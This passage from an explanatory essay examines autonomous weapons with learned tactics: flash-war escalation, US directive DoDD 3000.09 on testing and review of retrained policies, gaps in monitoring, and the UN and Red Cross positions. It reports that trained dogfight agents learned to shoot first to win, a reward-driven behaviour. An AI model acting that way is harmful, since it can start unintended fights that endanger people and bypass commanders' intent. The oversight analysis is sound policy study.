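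US targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. An April 2026 revision reviewed by Bloomberg warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future.

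Speed is a reason for automation, but not necessarily for learned tactics. A scripted system can fire at an incoming missile, and its designers know which conditions will make it fire. A learned policy is justified only if it does better than a scripted one against an enemy who adapts. What the automatic response can hit also matters, because a mistake in shooting at missiles over the sea will usually do less harm than a mistake in choosing targets in a city.

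A drone that loses communications can return, circle until the link is restored, or continue its attack under an order that expires. In the earlier example of a drone sent to destroy a bridge, the tank column turned back after an hour. An order that expired after 30 minutes would have prevented a pointless attack once the column had turned back, but it would also have left the bridge standing if the tanks had kept coming. The commander can choose the time limit without knowing which tactics the agent will use.

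### Escalation that neither side designed

Fast-reacting agents are more dangerous when both sides use them. Suppose patrol drones from two rival countries meet over disputed water. One points its nose at the other, which switches on a targeting radar, and within seconds both have fired, although neither government wanted a fight. Paul Scharre, an analyst and former Pentagon official, calls this a "flash war". The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while trading programs reacted to one another.

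A simple model shows why testing one side's system isn't enough. Suppose side A answers any use of force with $k_A$ times as much, and side B with $k_B$ times as much. After $n$ exchanges, the level of force has changed by a factor of

$$(k_A k_B)^n.$$

If each side answers with 10% more force than it received, the product of their two factors is 1.21, and force grows almost tenfold in 12 exchanges. That takes three days at six hours per exchange, long enough for the governments to talk, but only 12 seconds at one second per exchange. If B answered with 20% less than it received, the product would be 0.88 and the fight would die down, even with A's software unchanged. Escalation depends on the product, and each side can measure its own factor but is unlikely to have the other's software.

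Training can make an agent more likely to shoot first. A simulated dogfight ends after a few minutes and no war follows, so a reward function can favour shooting first unless it penalises starting a war. Heron's agents learned to shoot on the first pass, which helped them win a tournament but would be dangerous in a patrol aircraft during a crisis.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. The game is evidence of how people might use such systems in a crisis. But the players and the game's designers determined the machines' behaviour, so the game can't establish how trained policies would behave or how likely a flash war is.

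The observed case, the flash crash, shows that fast programs can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But it happened in a stock market, where the exchange can halt trading for everyone, and nobody has that power over two opposing armies. There appears to be no public record of a comparable incident between military systems.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* also gives a reason to think flash wars are less likely. It notes that arms-control experts already worried about automated escalation in the 1980s, and that this worry assumes militaries can build such systems. War is too rare and confusing to provide the plentiful data and many chances to train that AI needs. If this lack of training keeps learned agents out of strategic decisions, the danger is smaller but remains, because a fight between two patrols needs only tactical agents. Annett and Giordano recommend that wargames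 account for AI's effects on escalation. Wargames could do this by having separately trained agents meet in a simulator that continues after the first shot.

### What US policy requires of learned tactics

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every shot. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "clear human responsibility." None of these phrases specifies how much a commander must know about a tactic the agent found for itself.

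The directive's testing rules come closer. They require sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" against enemies who adapt. The more workable reading is that testers must anticipate the results, such as which targets the weapon attacks and where, since a strict reading would rule out any surprising manoeuvre. The directive supports this reading, because it also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from its operator, so it has to stop if the enemy has jammed the link.

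Designers must also use technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023) notes that this wording was new and links it to the rise of deep learning, whose networks are often hard to explain. How much explanation a learned tactic needs is still a matter of judgment.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The directive exempts several categories, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. An agent that flew an aircraft but left target selection and firing to the pilot would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the distinction depends on who selects and engages targets. It could then avoid senior review even if its maneuvers were novel.

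For retraining, the directive contains three relevant requirements.

| Check | When it applies | What it means for a retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Any change after initial operational testing | New tests |
| Legal review | An intended modification of the weapon | A new review, if retraining counts as a modification |
| Senior review | Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved | A new review only if the change falls outside the earlier approval |

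Retraining therefore requires new testing but doesn't automatically require a new senior review. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* urged the Pentagon to define how the review process would handle retrained models. The resulting clause depends on the word "substantially" and sets no threshold for applying it to a neural network.

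Testers could give the old and new policies the same 100,000 recorded situations and compare the actions they choose. If the actions differed in 500 situations, the agreement would be 99.5%. That might be acceptable if the 500 were small differences in throttle, but not if they were decisions to fire. The number of altered weights would be a poor threshold, because retraining can change every weight slightly without changing what the aircraft does, or change only a few and alter when it fires. Comparing actions would be especially useful if the Air Force begins updating software overnight, as Shield AI expects.

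Officials can also waive the senior review, for example in cases of "urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a later law that requires notification when officials grant waivers.

A newer memorandum on counter-drone weapons is meant to speed up approvals. According to a government release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, the services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It is unclear from the release whether new network weights count as a new configuration.

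The directive is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, making the deadline 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

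The memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. This requirement would cover an agent that has learned the wrong goal, but it would help a commander whose objectives have changed since training only if the agent can also accept new ones. The memorandum's definition of controllability includes monitoring a system's operation and correcting it. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties and privacy law.

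That monitoring may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, since there are more than 300 projects, some of those surveyed were at an early stage, and the report doesn't single out reinforcement learning. Still, a commander can't rely on monitoring to catch a bad tactic if the project's own officials don't know whether the monitoring will happen.

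### The UN talks and the Red Cross position

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Existing humanitarian law still applies to them, as A News explains, so armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties are the same whether a person, a script or a learned policy chose the tactic. None of them specifically covers retraining, but an army that can no longer predict what its retrained weapon will attack would have trouble meeting them.

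States have discussed more specific rules for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a report containing what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted the November review conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

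The conference agreed to less. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as A News reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The talks have therefore not yet produced any requirement for learned tactics or rule on when a retrained weapon needs a new review.

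The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. In its 2021 position, the ICRC uses "unpredictable" for weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The emphasis on effects matters for learned agents because unexpected tactics can still have predictable effects. An agent that could attack only enemy warships, in an area of sea with no other ships, might surprise its users with its tactics but not with what it hit. The drone that attacks any transmitter might fly in an ordinary way, yet its users couldn't predict what it would hit. By the same reasoning, retraining matters most when it could change what the weapon hits.
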